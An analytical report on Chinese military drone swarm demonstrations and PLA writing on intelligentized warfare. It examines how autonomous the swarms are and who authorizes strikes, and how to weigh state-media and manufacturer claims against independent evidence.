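# Chinese drone swarm demonstrations and the PLA's ideas of intelligentized warfare

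## Drone swarms, group-level autonomy and how to read Chinese military sources

A drone swarm is a group of drones that share information and adjust to one another in flight. The People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed forces of the Chinese Communist Party, has written about swarms for roughly two decades. More recently, Chinese companies and institutes have publicly flown swarms, or groups of drones that look like swarms. They have flown record formations and a large aircraft built to release smaller ones. They have also launched large numbers of drones from trucks and are working on launches from ships.

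PLA theorists treat all this as part of intelligentized warfare (智能化战争), their term for war shaped by artificial intelligence. It is the last of three overlapping stages, after mechanization and informatization. Informatization means using information technology for command, precision strikes, and space and cyber operations. Xi Jinping told the PLA in 2017 to speed up the third stage, as Bresnick (2024) recounts in *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

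China has developed and tested uncrewed aircraft since the 1960s. But *PRC Concepts for UAV Swarms in Future Warfare* (2025), a review of Chinese writings from 2019 to 2024 by the American research organization CNA, says the country largely lagged the leading military powers, especially in swarm research. The writings suggest that China intends to catch up, and the PLA now flies reconnaissance swarms in exercises for an amphibious landing, the operation it would need against Taiwan. CNA's *China Readies Drone Swarms for Future War* (2025) says it is not clear how autonomous these swarms are.

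### What makes a group of drones a swarm

Specialists have no agreed definition of a swarm. *Swarm Robotics*, a 2020 study by Ekelhof and Persi Paoli for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, proposed a working definition of a swarm as a system of several robots that coordinate their actions in pursuit of a common goal. Experts also disagree about the minimum size, with some accepting two robots and others wanting at least forty.

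Coordination is the harder condition to meet. Intel flew 1,218 drones at the 2018 Winter Olympics, a record at the time, but an external computer commanded all of them and the drones made no decisions themselves. In Perdix, an American test, 103 small drones released from combat aircraft worked out their paths as they flew. Planners asked for a flight plan for each drone, but none existed, so they needed a box of airspace to keep the drones in instead.

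Some cases fall between these two. Drones on preset paths may still sense their neighbours well enough to avoid collisions, which takes a little awareness but is hardly collaboration. Neither a spectator nor an analyst with a video can see the difference. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli write that without knowing the algorithms, it can be hard to tell a swarm from a large group of drones that ignore one another.

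### Three decisions inside the word "autonomous"

People call a swarm autonomous when software makes any of three quite different decisions.

The most ordinary job of a swarm's software is to divide tasks among the drones. It assigns one to search the northern field, another to relay the radio signal and another to fly at the radar. A person cannot steer each aircraft in a large group, so every real swarm leaves this to software. Group-level autonomy is the usual name for software's authority to divide tasks, routes or targets among the drones within a mission that a human has set.

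Choosing targets means deciding which ship or radar to go after. Software can do much of this without firing anything. In CARACaS, a US Navy project, uncrewed boats identify and classify unknown vessels, then coordinate to assign one boat to approach. In CODE, a programme of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, drones recommended actions to a human supervisor, who could approve or refuse them, or send the group to collect more data.

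Strike authorization, the decision that a particular target may be attacked, can stay with a person while software handles nearly everything else. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli describe an operator who picks the target and authorizes the swarm as a whole to engage, after which the swarm selects which members attack based on distance and payload. In *Commanding the Swarm* (2015), Paul Scharre imagined a crew in which one person monitors the health of the vehicles, another sets goals, and another approves high-risk actions such as the use of force.

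The three are distinct on paper but harder to separate when a human gives approval in advance. An operator who marks one radar on a screen and approves an attack on it has chosen the target and authorized the strike. If the operator instead approves, before launch, attacks on any air-defence radar inside a given area, a human has authorized a category of target and software picks the individual radars. In both cases, the operator could truthfully say that a human authorized the strike.

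Loose wording makes this worse. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli themselves write of future swarms that "autonomously distribute targets among themselves". That could mean that the drones divide up a list of targets a human has already approved, or that they first find the targets themselves.

### Four ways to coordinate a swarm

Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, was then at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. In *Robotics on the Battlefield Part II* (2014), he had argued that cooperating robots would bring mass, coordination and speed to the battlefield. His 2015 article sorted the ways of commanding them into four models, from most to least centralized.

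| Model | How the drones settle who does what | Communications needed | Cost in predictability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centralized | Each drone reports to one planner, which tasks every drone separately | High bandwidth to and from the planner | Lowest, since one planner issues all the instructions |
| Hierarchical | Squad-level controllers direct small groups and take orders from controllers above them | High bandwidth up the chain, though squads can react locally | Low for the overall plan, higher within each squad |
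| Consensus | Drones vote or hold an auction for each task | Low-bandwidth links between drones | Higher: the operator knows the rules but not the outcome |
| Emergent | Each drone reacts to its neighbours or its surroundings, as birds in a flock do | No direct link between drones | Highest: nobody can list the drones' actions in advance |

In an auction, each drone sends a bid showing how well placed it is to do a job, and the drone with the best bid gets the job. This can take several rounds, which slows the decision. Emergent coordination uses no messages, so there are none for an enemy to jam. Drones watch one another or respond to changes that other drones have made in the environment, the way termites build a mound.

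Centralized control has the opposite weakness, because an attacker who disables the planner can cripple the whole group. Designers can reduce this risk by setting rules for which drone takes over. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli give the example of a swarm in which the surviving drone with the lowest tail number, or the one flying highest, takes over if it has the equipment to lead.

A commander who expects heavy jamming therefore has a reason to prefer the models whose behaviour is hardest to predict. This is relevant to China because one of the worries Bresnick found in Chinese defence journals was how to keep communications working in a high-intensity war. How much unpredictability is tolerable depends on the target. Resilience and speed may matter most in a mass attack on air defences, but Ekelhof and Persi Paoli suggest that predictability may matter more against soft targets.

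Some designs partly avoid the dilemma. Drones can carry a fixed set of behaviours and switch between them when ordered to or in response to what they sense. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli liken this to a soldier's standing procedures. The approach still works if the communications link is lost, and it remains fairly predictable until the drones meet a situation that nobody programmed them for. Scharre's preferred swarm would switch between control models in flight, using bandwidth when it was available and falling back on decentralized decisions when it was not.

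The drones in a swarm are linked to each other and to an operator. In what follows, "link loss" means losing the link to the operator. A swarm that coordinates by consensus could keep assigning tasks by auction after losing that link. The coordination model also doesn't determine who authorizes a strike. A leaderless flock can have a rule that no weapon is released without a human signal, and a tightly centralized swarm can lack one.

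### "In the loop" in Chinese and in English

English-language writing usually describes human involvement by saying that a human is "in", "on" or "out of" the loop. American analysts commonly tie these phrases to categories in Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, which was revised in 2023. With a human in the loop, the weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. With a human on the loop, the weapon can select and engage targets by itself, while an operator watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, the weapon selects and engages targets without that supervision.

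Chinese authors use phrases that translate literally as "in the loop" and "on the loop" but may mean something different from the English terms. The clearest example is a table that Li Jiafu published in 2018, which Chen and Stewart reported in April 2025 in work for the China Aerospace Studies Institute, a US Air Force research centre. Li uses "in the loop" to mean that a person operates the machine remotely throughout. His "on the loop" gives the machine more freedom but still requires a human for kinetic strikes, which use physical force rather than methods such as jamming.

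So Li's "on the loop" is close to what an American would call "in the loop", at least for missiles and warheads. If a Chinese journal article said that swarms will move from human-in-the-loop to human-on-the-loop operation, an American reader would probably conclude that the author wants machines to fire unless somebody stops them. By Li's definitions, the author would want drones to fly and search without a pilot but still need human approval before they fire. Conversely, a Chinese officer using Li's definitions could read an American document about on-the-loop weapons and wrongly assume that a human approves each strike.

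Li's table is one author's scheme, and other Chinese writers need not follow it, so using it to translate their terms mechanically would also be rash. Some of them write mainly about how the US military develops AI and may well use American definitions. The only safe approach is to check what each author says the human actually does. This matters because PLA texts tend to tie autonomy to non-lethal tasks, and a careless translation of "on the loop" can hide that pattern.

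### Which Chinese sources carry weight

The most authoritative sources are China's defence white papers, which the government publishes, and *The Science of Military Strategy*, a textbook that the PLA's Academy of Military Science and its National Defence University have both issued in several editions. They are good evidence of what the leadership will say in public or wants its officers to learn, but they are rarely specific enough to establish how a particular drone behaves. The 2019 white paper refers to the PLA's growing attention to "intelligence" in warfare, but Bresnick found in 2024 that the PLA had released no official guidance on its concepts for intelligentized warfare, and he calls the definitions purposefully vague. A topic's absence from these sources proves little, since the PLA could well have rules on strike authorization, for example, in documents it keeps to itself.

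The journal *China Military Science* and the newspaper *PLA Daily* rank a step lower. The Academy of Military Science publishes the journal, and the newspaper is the organ of the Central Military Commission, the party body that commands the PLA. Articles in them show that an idea is in circulation and that editors will print it, but not that anyone has adopted it.

Bresnick's study gives a fair picture of what we can learn from such writing. He read 130 articles on military AI, published between 2020 and 2022 in a wide range of Chinese journals, and focused on 59 that discussed obstacles. People affiliated with the PLA wrote 20 of the 59, engineers and researchers in the defence industry wrote 16, and academics at non-PLA universities wrote 12. Authors outside the PLA probably see little sensitive material, and those inside may not know about the latest work or have permission to discuss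 it. Criticizing the PLA can damage a career, and censors can remove a publication. Bresnick therefore makes no claim about how much influence his authors have.

He does make two points in the journals' favour. They are written for other Chinese specialists, so he thinks they are unlikely to misrepresent a technology deliberately. And when an author recommends that China develop some capability, he takes this as a sign that the PLA lacks it. That is a sensible way to read people who cannot complain openly.

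State television, manufacturers and trade-show stands are the least authoritative sources on what the PLA intends, but they are often the best evidence about hardware. Film of an aircraft leaving a launcher is evidence that the launcher works, which a white paper cannot provide, though the film may have been edited. Film cannot show the software, and the people who describe it usually want to sell a product or promote a country.

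Even so, a broadcast can reveal something unintentionally. In May 2021 a Chinese company announced a test of a launcher for up to 200 fixed-wing drones. On state television, a senior colonel of the PLA Air Force called it a very important step towards a "true swarm". He meant this as praise, but it implied that the system was not yet a true swarm. His remark is better evidence of the state of the technology in 2021 than the launcher's stated capacity.

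### Five questions for a demonstration

A recent claim by the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), that one person can control a swarm of 96 drones, is a useful test case. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (2026) quotes a 2026 state-media video in which CETC engineers also say that the drones can complete the mission together "even with zero signal" and can work without human control.

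1. What did the human decide? One operator for 96 drones is a ratio. It is compatible with a person who approves every target, and equally with one who presses a launch button and goes to lunch.

2. What did the software decide? Keeping formation, dividing tasks and recognizing targets are separate achievements. The most persuasive footage would show the drones coping with something outside the script, such as the sudden loss of one of their number, with the others taking over its job.

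3. What happens on link loss? A swarm might fly home, circle, carry on searching with its weapons locked, finish an attack that a human had already approved, or pick new targets. "Zero signal" does not distinguish between these. It does not even say which signal has gone: the operator's, the satellite navigation or the drones' own. And the "mission" could be a bombing run or a mapping survey.

4. Who makes the claim? Here it is a manufacturer's engineers, speaking through state media. Their statement is evidence of what CETC wants buyers and viewers to believe its product can do. The PLA has not thereby said that it would use the product in that way.

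5. What has an independent party checked? The Foreign Policy Research Institute thinks that CETC's claim, taken together with similar ones from China's civilian sector, adds some credibility. Perhaps it does, but several sellers making the same boast is thin corroboration. Outsiders can sometimes work out from film where a flight took place and roughly how many drones took part. To learn whether the software waits for a human before a strike, they would need access to the software, or a test in which somebody independent cuts the link.

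## Record formation flights and what they prove

Since 2016, Chinese companies and institutes have claimed a series of records for the number of drones flown together. The table lists the main ones, along with an American flight from the same period and a 2020 Chinese weapons test on which accounts differ widely.

| Flown or reported | Operator | Number | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2016 | US Department of Defense (Perdix) | 103 | Fixed-wing, released from fighter aircraft |
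| Shown November 2016 | CETC | 67 | Fixed-wing |
| June 2017 | CETC | 119 | Fixed-wing, launched by catapult |
| October or November 2017 | A CETC research academy | 200 | Fixed-wing |
| May 2018 | EHang | 1,374 | Light-show drones |
| September 2020 | The same CETC academy | Up to 11 in formation on film | Fixed-wing attack drones, launched from tubes |
| November 2026 | A Chinese team | 116 | Underwater vehicles |

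The operators themselves supplied the figures for the fixed-wing flights of 2016 and 2017, and no outsider appears to have checked them.

### The fixed-wing flights of 2016 and 2017

The US Navy held the record, with 50 drones, until CETC claimed 67 at the Zhuhai air show in November 2016, according to Mönch's *Swarm Intelligence Key to Future Development*. At the same show, CETC and Tsinghua University released a video of drones flying patterns generated by their network, according to Popular Science's *China is making 1,000-UAV drone swarms now*. These drones carried no weapons, and the makers used computer graphics to show drones hunting down a missile launcher in a city and diving into it.

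CETC's claim may already have been out of date. The 103 Perdix drones flew on 26 October 2016, according to The Black Vault, a website that republishes government documents, but the Department of Defense (2017) did not announce the test until 9 January 2017. When CETC flew 119 drones that June, state media left out Perdix. China Daily's *China launches record-breaking drone swarm* (2017) and CGTN's *China launches world-record swarm of 119 drones* (2017) both gave the previous record as 67. Feng (2017) wrote in the Financial Times report *Drone swarms vs conventional arms* that CETC had broken an American record. If she meant Perdix, the margin was 16 drones rather than 52. The figure of 119 is also slightly uncertain, since Popular Science gives 117.

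CETC could claim a record only for fixed-wing aircraft, because the Chinese company EHang had flown 1,000 drones earlier in 2017, as the journalist Stephen Chen noted in *Chinese defence firm claims drone formation world record*. Drones with several rotors can hover while they wait for the others, but fixed-wing drones have to keep moving to stay up. Feng describes huge rubber bands launching CETC's drones one at a time. If the crew had launched one every five seconds, the first drone would have circled for nearly ten minutes before the last one joined it. Gathering 119 such aircraft into a formation takes skill, but engineers could have planned all the circling and joining beforehand.

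The China Academy of Electronics and Information Technology (CAEIT), a CETC subsidiary, set the next record with 200 fixed-wing drones. Tate (2020), writing for the defence publisher Janes, dates the flight to November 2017, while other reports imply October. CETC publicized the figure at an AI event in Beijing in May 2018, and Yicai Global's *CETC Breaks Record for Biggest Fixed Wing Drone Swarm* called it only a national record. Ma (2018) wrote in *中国固定翼无人机集群再创记录 200架协同飞行*, a Chinese-language report for the Global Times, that China and the United States had taken turns breaking the record since 2015.

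None of this shows which side had the better software. In 2017, the Jamestown Foundation's *Swarms at War* described the sophistication of the two countries' efforts as difficult to compare. CETC called swarm intelligence the core of AI for uncrewed systems, but it reported only catapult take-offs and formations from the June flight, and drones can do both on preset paths.

### The 2020 test: 48 tubes, 11 drones or 200

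In September 2020 CAEIT tested loitering munitions, small drones that circle over an area and then dive into a target. It launched them from a box of 48 tubes on a truck and from helicopters. CETC released footage on 13 October. Tate describes the drones in it as a small swarm, and The War Zone's *China Conducts Test Of Massive Suicide Drone Swarm Launched From A Box* reports up to 11 of them flying in formation.

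Chen and Stewart, however, write that the test involved 200 drones. They may have mistaken a claim about the system's capacity for a count of the drones flown. Army Recognition, citing a Global Times report, wrote that the system can launch up to 200 drones at once, which would take five of the 48-tube trucks or a crew reloading the tubes. The figure might instead come from CAEIT's 2017 flight, which several articles on the 2020 test mention in passing. The capacity claim seems the more likely source, because it concerns the 2020 system itself and because the launcher that a Chinese company announced in 2021 had the same maximum of 200. Either way, nothing in the descriptions of the footage suggests that 200 drones were in the air.

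The film shows a person at the controls, which the bigger flights did not. An operator directs the drones' movements on a touch screen, and the drones send back pictures as their cameras zero in on mock targets. Army Recognition says a munition of this kind attacks when it receives the order, which is consistent with a human authorizing each strike. However, the same article quotes a prediction that such drones could "automatically" identify and attack targets at sea and on the coast.

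It is harder to say how much the software contributed. Defaiya's *China Tests ‘Barrage Swarm’ Launcher of 48 Attack Drones* (2020) suggests that the system relied on a chip CETC had announced a year earlier. CETC claimed that the chip could plan missions, network the drones, recognize targets and make decisions, and that it had already controlled swarms. A Chinese defence magazine called the system the country's first practical one. But in the South China Morning Post's *China tests swarm of ‘suicide drones’ launched from a truck and helicopters*, a military insider said that the work was at an early stage, that jamming was a key worry, and that the military had found its AI too slow to react. The insider had less reason than CETC to oversell the system, and nothing in the film contradicts him.

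### How a light show works

The largest formations have had nothing to do with weapons. EHang flew 1,374 illuminated drones over Xi'an for 13 minutes in 2018 and took the Guinness record from Intel, as DW's *Chinese firm breaks record with over 1,300 drones* (2018) reported. Later shows have far outgrown that one. The basic method is much the same at any size:

1. A designer draws a series of pictures as points in the air, with one point for each drone.

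2. Software on a ground computer decides which drone goes to which point and when. It works out a timed path for every drone and keeps the paths far enough apart to avoid collisions. DMDUAV's *Outdoor Kongming lantern UAV*, a Chinese manufacturer's specification for a show drone, gives a spacing of five metres.

3. The crew loads each path onto its drone and sets the drones out on the ground in their starting positions.

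4. After take-off, each drone compares the position it gets from navigation satellites with the position its path requires at that moment, and corrects the difference. DMDUAV's model uses both the American GPS and the Chinese BeiDou satellites.

5. The crew watches the whole group on a map on the ground computer, ready to step in if something goes wrong.

Everything that looks like teamwork is worked out in the second step, before take-off. In flight, a drone that forms one petal of a flower needs its own position and the time, but no information about the other drones. Ma describes such drones as striking poses in the air to a preset program.

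Precision can make formation flights look more sophisticated than they are. EHang claimed that the drones in a late 2017 show strayed by no more than two centimetres horizontally and one vertically. Ordinary satellite positioning is accurate only to within metres, so a company that wants centimetre accuracy has to add corrections from a ground station whose exact location it knows. This is good engineering, but it demonstrates accurate navigation rather than cooperation between drones.

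EHang's drones also landed automatically if they could not reach their programmed positions, following a safety rule that a programmer wrote in advance. An article on the China Aerospace Studies Institute's website took this as a boast by EHang that its swarms could repair themselves and improvise. That reads far too much into the rule, because for a swarm to repair itself, another drone would have to detect the gap in the formation and move to fill it.

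*A Chinese Team Made A Big Splash With A Drone Swarm* (Hively, November 2026) reported that a Chinese team had set a world record with 116 underwater drones. Satellite signals do not reach submerged vehicles, and ordinary radio fades within a short distance in seawater. The drones therefore have to estimate their own positions, surface for a satellite fix, or use sound or light to locate themselves and communicate. This makes navigating a hundred vehicles harder under water than in the air. However, drones that estimate their positions well enough could still follow a script, so the number 116 does not show whether they coordinated with each other.

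### What changes when drones replan in flight

The Perdix drones had no such script. According to the *Perdix Fact Sheet* from the Pentagon's Strategic Capabilities Office, they share information, make decisions jointly and have no leader, and the group adapts when drones join or leave.

Suppose an operator orders such a swarm to survey a field. The drones exchange positions before and during the flight. They divide the field into strips, and each plots a route over its own strip. If one crashes, the others detect that its messages have stopped, divide the rest of its strip among themselves and plot new routes. The operator does not need to know which drone failed or which ones took over.

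A human still chooses the swarm's overall task, such as watching a field, and the Strategic Capabilities Office compares this to a sports coach calling a "play". The drones work out how to carry out the play but cannot change it, so the operator can roughly predict what they will do. Perdix therefore had group-level autonomy over tasks and routes, while a person controlled the mission. The fact sheet lists low-altitude surveillance as the drones' main use, and the Department of Defense stressed in its announcement that humans would always be in the loop. The Pentagon was promoting its own project, so its account deserves the same caution as CETC's. It is more informative only because it specifies how decisions are divided between the person and the software.

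Ten thousand scripted drones can display less group-level autonomy than a hundred that replan in flight. In a scripted show, software on the ground assigns every position before take-off, and each drone decides only whether to abort and land. Adding another ten thousand drones requires more planning and more work from the crew, but the drones still make no decisions as a group.

Coordinating a swarm gets harder with every drone added. The Strategic Capabilities Office says that every Perdix communicates with every other Perdix. The number of pairs among n drones is n(n − 1)/2, so 103 drones form 5,253 pairs and ten thousand would form almost 50 million. Designers of very large swarms would have to let each drone communicate with only a few neighbours, or put some drones in charge of others. A group's size is therefore some evidence of how good its software is if observers already know that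 the drones coordinate in flight, but very little evidence otherwise.

Engineers could script even the loss of a drone and the others' response to it, so a convincing test has to include something they didn't plan. CETC announced such a test in May 2018, when it publicized its 200-drone record. Ma describes it as a contest for fully autonomous swarms, due to start that June. The rules banned satellite positioning and any human intervention from take-off to landing, so the drones had to sense their surroundings for themselves.

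In one event, a formation had to fly through four randomly placed gates. More drones, tighter spacing and higher speed all earned points, but drones counted only if they could find the gates. In another, the drones searched an area containing real and dummy targets and had to hit the real ones, losing points for each dummy they hit. The last event required the drones to dock one after another with a leading aircraft in flight.

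The search event delegated more to software than any of the record flights did. No human was allowed to intervene, so software had to choose the targets and carry out the attack. The rules show that CETC wanted engineers to work on this problem, and Ma reports that winning technology would get priority consideration for Chinese air force projects. But this was a contest on a range, and its rules do not show that the PLA would fight without human intervention.

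### What record flights are good evidence of

CETC itself has since warned against judging swarms by their size. In a September 2026 article summarized by the Global Times, its Intelligent Technology Research Institute complained that hundreds of drones flying together easily impress people, and said that looking impressive is not the same as being effective in combat. The institute proposed judging swarms on five capabilities, including survivability. CETC now sells swarm systems and may want to set itself apart from companies that put on shows, but its warning carries some weight because it became known for record flights itself.

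A record does show that a company can produce drones in volume. The company has to build more than a thousand at an affordable price to fly a thousand at once, and nearly all of them have to work on the same evening. Cheap parts make this possible for armed forces too. The Strategic Capabilities Office built its Perdix drones entirely from commercial components and had flown more than 670 of them by the time of its fact sheet. It wanted companies that could make them in batches of up to 1,000.

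The Chinese flights show the clearest progress in launch rate. CETC went from launching drones with rubber bands in 2017 to using a truck with 48 loaded tubes in 2020, and The War Zone thought one such truck could launch all its drones within seconds. The 2020 test was therefore an advance over the 200-drone flight, even though it used far fewer drones. A defender has much less time to react when the attackers arrive together than when a crew launches them one by one. The truck-launched systems that China showed in 2026 continue this work.

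Light shows also prove that satellite navigation and radio links have become cheap enough to put on every drone, though the shows test this equipment only in favourable conditions. DMDUAV's show drones have a radio range of 500 to 1,000 metres, depending on the version, and can fly in winds of up to five metres a second, a gentle breeze. An enemy could disrupt the formation by jamming the satellite signals. The Foreign Policy Research Institute found a Chinese civilian data link with a range of 100 kilometres and doubted that many civilian customers would need it. The institute also considers China far ahead of other countries in making batteries, which limit how far small drones can fly and how much they can carry.

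Drones do not have to coordinate to be dangerous. The War Zone pointed out that loitering munitions did devastating damage in the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh when one side used many of them, without a networked swarm. A drone that flies to fixed coordinates can hit a fuel tank or a parked aircraft on its own, and a few hundred arriving together could exhaust an air defence. People would pick every target before launch, so an army could attack on that scale while delegating almost nothing to software.

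## The truck-launched swarm tests shown in January and March 2026

In early 2026 the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV showed two tests in which trucks launched fixed-wing drones. The developers say these drones divide tasks among themselves in flight. A PLA university ran the test shown in January. CETC, which had already launched loitering munitions from a 48-tube truck in 2020, built the system shown in March. In the March broadcast, an engineer told viewers they were about to see an "autonomous strike".

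### One soldier and 200 drones

The National University of Defence Technology, which the trade site DroneXL calls the PLA's primary institution for research on autonomous weapons, ran the test shown in January 2026. CCTV broadcast it on the 20th, according to the Asia Society's newsletter *PLA Watch* (Morris, Gao and Cheng, 2026). CCTV said that one person can control more than 200 fixed-wing drones launched simultaneously from several vehicles, according to an agency report that drew on the South China Morning Post and was carried by the Indian broadcaster NDTV.

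The technology site Tom's Hardware reported that the launch vehicle was the Swarm-1, which holds 48 drones. A single salvo of more than 200 drones therefore needs at least five trucks. The "one soldier" figure doesn't include the trucks' drivers or the people who load the tubes and maintain the aircraft.

Whether 200 drones flew together is less clear than the headlines suggest. CCTV used the phrase "can control", which describes a capacity. DroneXL wrote that the footage showed one operator directing 200 drones, but NDTV described researchers watching the live status of "multiple drones" on a screen. Some accounts of the 2020 truck test may have confused capacity with the number of drones flown, and reports of the 2026 tests may have done the same.

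CCTV said each drone could switch between reconnaissance, distraction and striking. It attributed the swarm's abilities to extensive "offline" training in simulators and real flights. Engineers normally use "offline" for training that ends before the software goes into service, so the drones were probably choosing among behaviours they had already learned rather than learning new ones as they flew.

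Xiang Xiaojia, a research fellow at the university, told CCTV that the drones form a swarm through "interconnection and autonomous negotiation". Taken literally, this would be a form of consensus coordination. It is consistent with DroneXL's argument that a person who "controls" 200 drones from one screen typically sets objectives and monitors their status, while software handles routes, collision avoidance and the division of tasks. No operator could fly all 200 by hand if the software failed mid-mission.

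Morris and colleagues think that the PLA has made drone warfare part of its annual training requirements. Their January example is a navy unit practising against waves of attack drones flown by its own opposition force. The 200-drone test, though, came from a research institution, with researchers watching the screens. An ordinary army unit running such a swarm in an exercise would be much stronger evidence that the PLA was ready to use one.

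### What Xiang claimed about jamming

A jammer drowns out a drone's radio signals with noise. DroneXL writes that Russian jamming at first neutralized 90 per cent of Ukraine's drones, so a swarm that could keep operating despite jamming would be valuable.

Xiang told CCTV that the university had developed an anti-jamming algorithm and tested it amid electromagnetic interference. Xiang said drones that carry it can still plan their flight paths and conduct "swarm coverage searches", in which they divide an area among themselves and search all of it. In the remarks NDTV relays, Xiang does not claim that a jammed swarm would attack anything, or specify whether the interference affected the link to the operator, the links between the drones or their satellite navigation.

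The claim is also easier to meet than it sounds. If the software assigns each drone a strip of ground before launch, the group can cover the whole area without exchanging messages, as long as each drone can work out its own position. Replanning after a loss, as the Perdix drones were designed to do, would be much harder during jamming. Xiang mentioned both negotiation and jamming, but did not say that the drones can keep negotiating while they are jammed.

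Press reports went beyond what Xiang said. A Tom's Hardware headline described the drones as cooperating "even after losing communication with operator". That is a reasonable guess at what Xiang meant, but Xiang did not mention the operator's link. In May the Dubai newspaper Al Bayan (2026) went further, citing CCTV, and reported that the drones could continue their missions after losing direct contact with the operator. A mission can include a strike, so readers who knew that each drone could switch to a strike role might easily have concluded that China had tested a swarm that attacks without any contact with a human operator.

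Xiang's quoted words support only the claim that the drones can fly and search without a link. A drone can do both with its weapon locked and report what it found when the link comes back. That claim would fit Li Jiafu's definition of "on the loop", which still requires a human for kinetic strikes.

### How drones could negotiate a strike

The university has not published its algorithm. The example below uses invented numbers and assumes an auction because machines commonly divide tasks that way.

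Three drones have three jobs to do. Each drone bids the number of minutes it would need for each job, and the lowest bidder gets that job.

| Drone | Scouting | Decoy | Strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| C | 5 | 4 | 4 |

1. Each drone broadcasts its three bids, so all of them hold the same table.

2. Each drone applies the same rule to the table and gets the same answer, without needing a leader. A wins the scouting job with 2, B wins the decoy job with 3 and C wins the strike with 4. The total is nine minutes, and the next best way of sharing out the jobs takes eleven.

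3. The enemy shoots down C. A and B stop receiving its messages and, after a set delay, delete its row.

4. The strike is now vacant. A has bid 6 for it and B has bid 5, so B takes it.

No human chose B, but how much this matters depends on what a human approved beforehand. If the operator approved an attack on one particular radar, that approval still applies when a different drone hits the same radar a minute later. This is group-level autonomy over tasks, and few people would object to it.

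But if the strike job was to hit any command vehicle in a certain valley, B also takes over the choice of vehicle. B may well pick a different one than C would have, because it arrives later and from another direction, with a different view of the valley.

The fourth step is more complicated because B already has a job. If the software chose only the two quickest jobs, A would keep scouting and B would remain a decoy, for a total of five minutes, and the strike would not happen. Having B strike while A scouts takes seven minutes. B therefore switches only if a person has ranked strikes above decoys, so a human still makes an important decision, but in advance.

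Designers could use the same ranking to keep a person involved, by adding a rule that a vacant strike job stays vacant until the operator reassigns it. The drones could still trade scouting and decoy jobs. Nothing reported from the January broadcast shows whether the university's software has such a rule.

Jamming would disrupt this auction because A and B cannot distinguish a destroyed drone from one whose radio is jammed. If C is alive but silent, it strikes after four minutes, and B arrives soon afterwards and attacks the same target again. If the jammer also separates A from B, each may treat itself as the only survivor and take on the strike. This duplication wastes munitions if the operator approved one target, and could lead to more attacks than the operator intended if the approval covered a type of target.

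### Atlas picks one vehicle out of three

CETC's Atlas system has three kinds of vehicle. The Swarm-2 launcher, which debuted at the Zhuhai air show in November 2024, carries 48 fixed-wing drones. A command vehicle directs up to 96 drones, the full load of two launchers. A support vehicle handles logistics and maintenance, according to SlashGear's *China's New Drone Swarm System Allegedly Controls Over 90 Aircraft*.

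On 25 March CCTV broadcast what it called the first "full-process" demonstration of Atlas. The most direct account in English is CCTV+'s *China-Drone Swarm Operations System* (2026), the script and shot list for a 79-second clip that the broadcaster distributed abroad. The crew had set up three similar-looking targets on a test range. According to the script, Atlas carried out reconnaissance, identified the command vehicle among the three and launched the drones, which locked on to the vehicle in mid-air and hit it.

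EurAsian Times' *96 Drones, One Operator* (2026) puts the launch before the identification, the reverse of CCTV+'s order. If CCTV+'s order is right, something other than the newly launched drones must have done the scouting, perhaps drones already in the air, and a person could have reviewed the result and approved the attack before the launch. In EurAsian Times' account, the software picked the vehicle when the drones were already on their way. Neither outlet explains what carried out the reconnaissance.

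Picking the right vehicle from three in a single trial is weak evidence that the software could identify it, because software choosing at random would succeed a third of the time. Five correct picks in five independent trials would have been far more convincing, since random choice would have only a 1-in-243 chance of producing them. CCTV showed one trial and did not report how many others the crew had flown or how the software recognized the command vehicle. The software might have used the vehicle's shape, heat or radio transmissions, and CETC could have trained it on that same vehicle.

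A Swarm-2 truck launches one drone every three seconds to keep them safely apart, so the last of its 48 drones leaves 141 seconds after the first. That is slower than The War Zone's guess that the 2020 truck could launch all its drones within seconds. Al Bayan reports that the Swarm-2's drones can fly at up to 100 kilometres an hour. At that speed, the first drone would be nearly four kilometres away when the last one took off. To arrive together, the early drones would have to circle, take a longer route or fly more slowly.

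Al Bayan also reports an endurance of more than an hour, which implies a range of somewhat over 100 kilometres. According to EurAsian Times, the Chinese military commentator Wang Yunfei suggested to the Global Times that drones with ranges of hundreds or even thousands of kilometres could carry out deep strikes. If Al Bayan's figures are right, Wang must have had much larger aircraft in mind. The small drones would be better suited to Wang's other suggestions, which were attacking air defences in waves from several directions and loitering over a target before a strike.

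The crew can choose which types of drone to load and the order in which to launch them. Army Recognition's *China’s New Atlas Drone Swarm System Demonstrates How Algorithm-Driven Warfare Becomes Operational* (2026) describes reconnaissance drones going first, or electronic warfare drones flying ahead of the attackers to disrupt the defences. The choice of drones would also limit which ones could take over a strike in an auction of the kind described above, because a drone with no warhead cannot bid for a strike.

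### Who authorized the strike

None of these accounts answers this question. CCTV+'s shot list includes an operator "working" and a screen with a "designated target", but not who designated it. Zhang Wei, an engineer who narrated part of the test, said the swarm had "autonomously identified the command vehicle" and added, "Next, we will carry out an autonomous strike." The "we" might refer to a crew about to give an order or just be how a presenter talks. As a drone closed in, Zhang invited viewers to see whether it could hit the target, so he sounds more like a commentator than the person in control.

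"Autonomous strike" is equally ambiguous. It could mean that a drone guided itself to a vehicle that a person had approved as a target, as many existing missiles can, or that no person approved the attack.

Foreign reports differ on how much the human operator controls. Army Recognition writes that one operator can "supervise" up to 96 drones, but does not discuss who approves a strike. SlashGear writes that Atlas "allegedly controlled everything on its own". Top Indian News' *AI Takes the Battlefield* (2026) goes furthest, with a headline about swarms that can "Search and Destroy Without Orders". CCTV's script does not support that claim, because it includes an operator and does not specify what orders the operator gave.

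Wang's remarks are more restrained. *China unveils 96-unit Atlas drone swarm system* (2026), from the Azerbaijani news agency Report, quotes Wang as listing target recognition, task allocation and route planning among the tasks the drones can do independently. The list does not include the decision to attack. This omission is weak evidence of what the system can do, because Wang is a commentator and may not know how CETC's software works.

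At least three versions of events fit what CCTV showed. Someone at the console may have looked at an image of the vehicle and approved the strike. Before the test began, someone may have approved an attack on whatever the software identified as a command vehicle. Or the software may have identified the vehicle and attacked it without any human approval.

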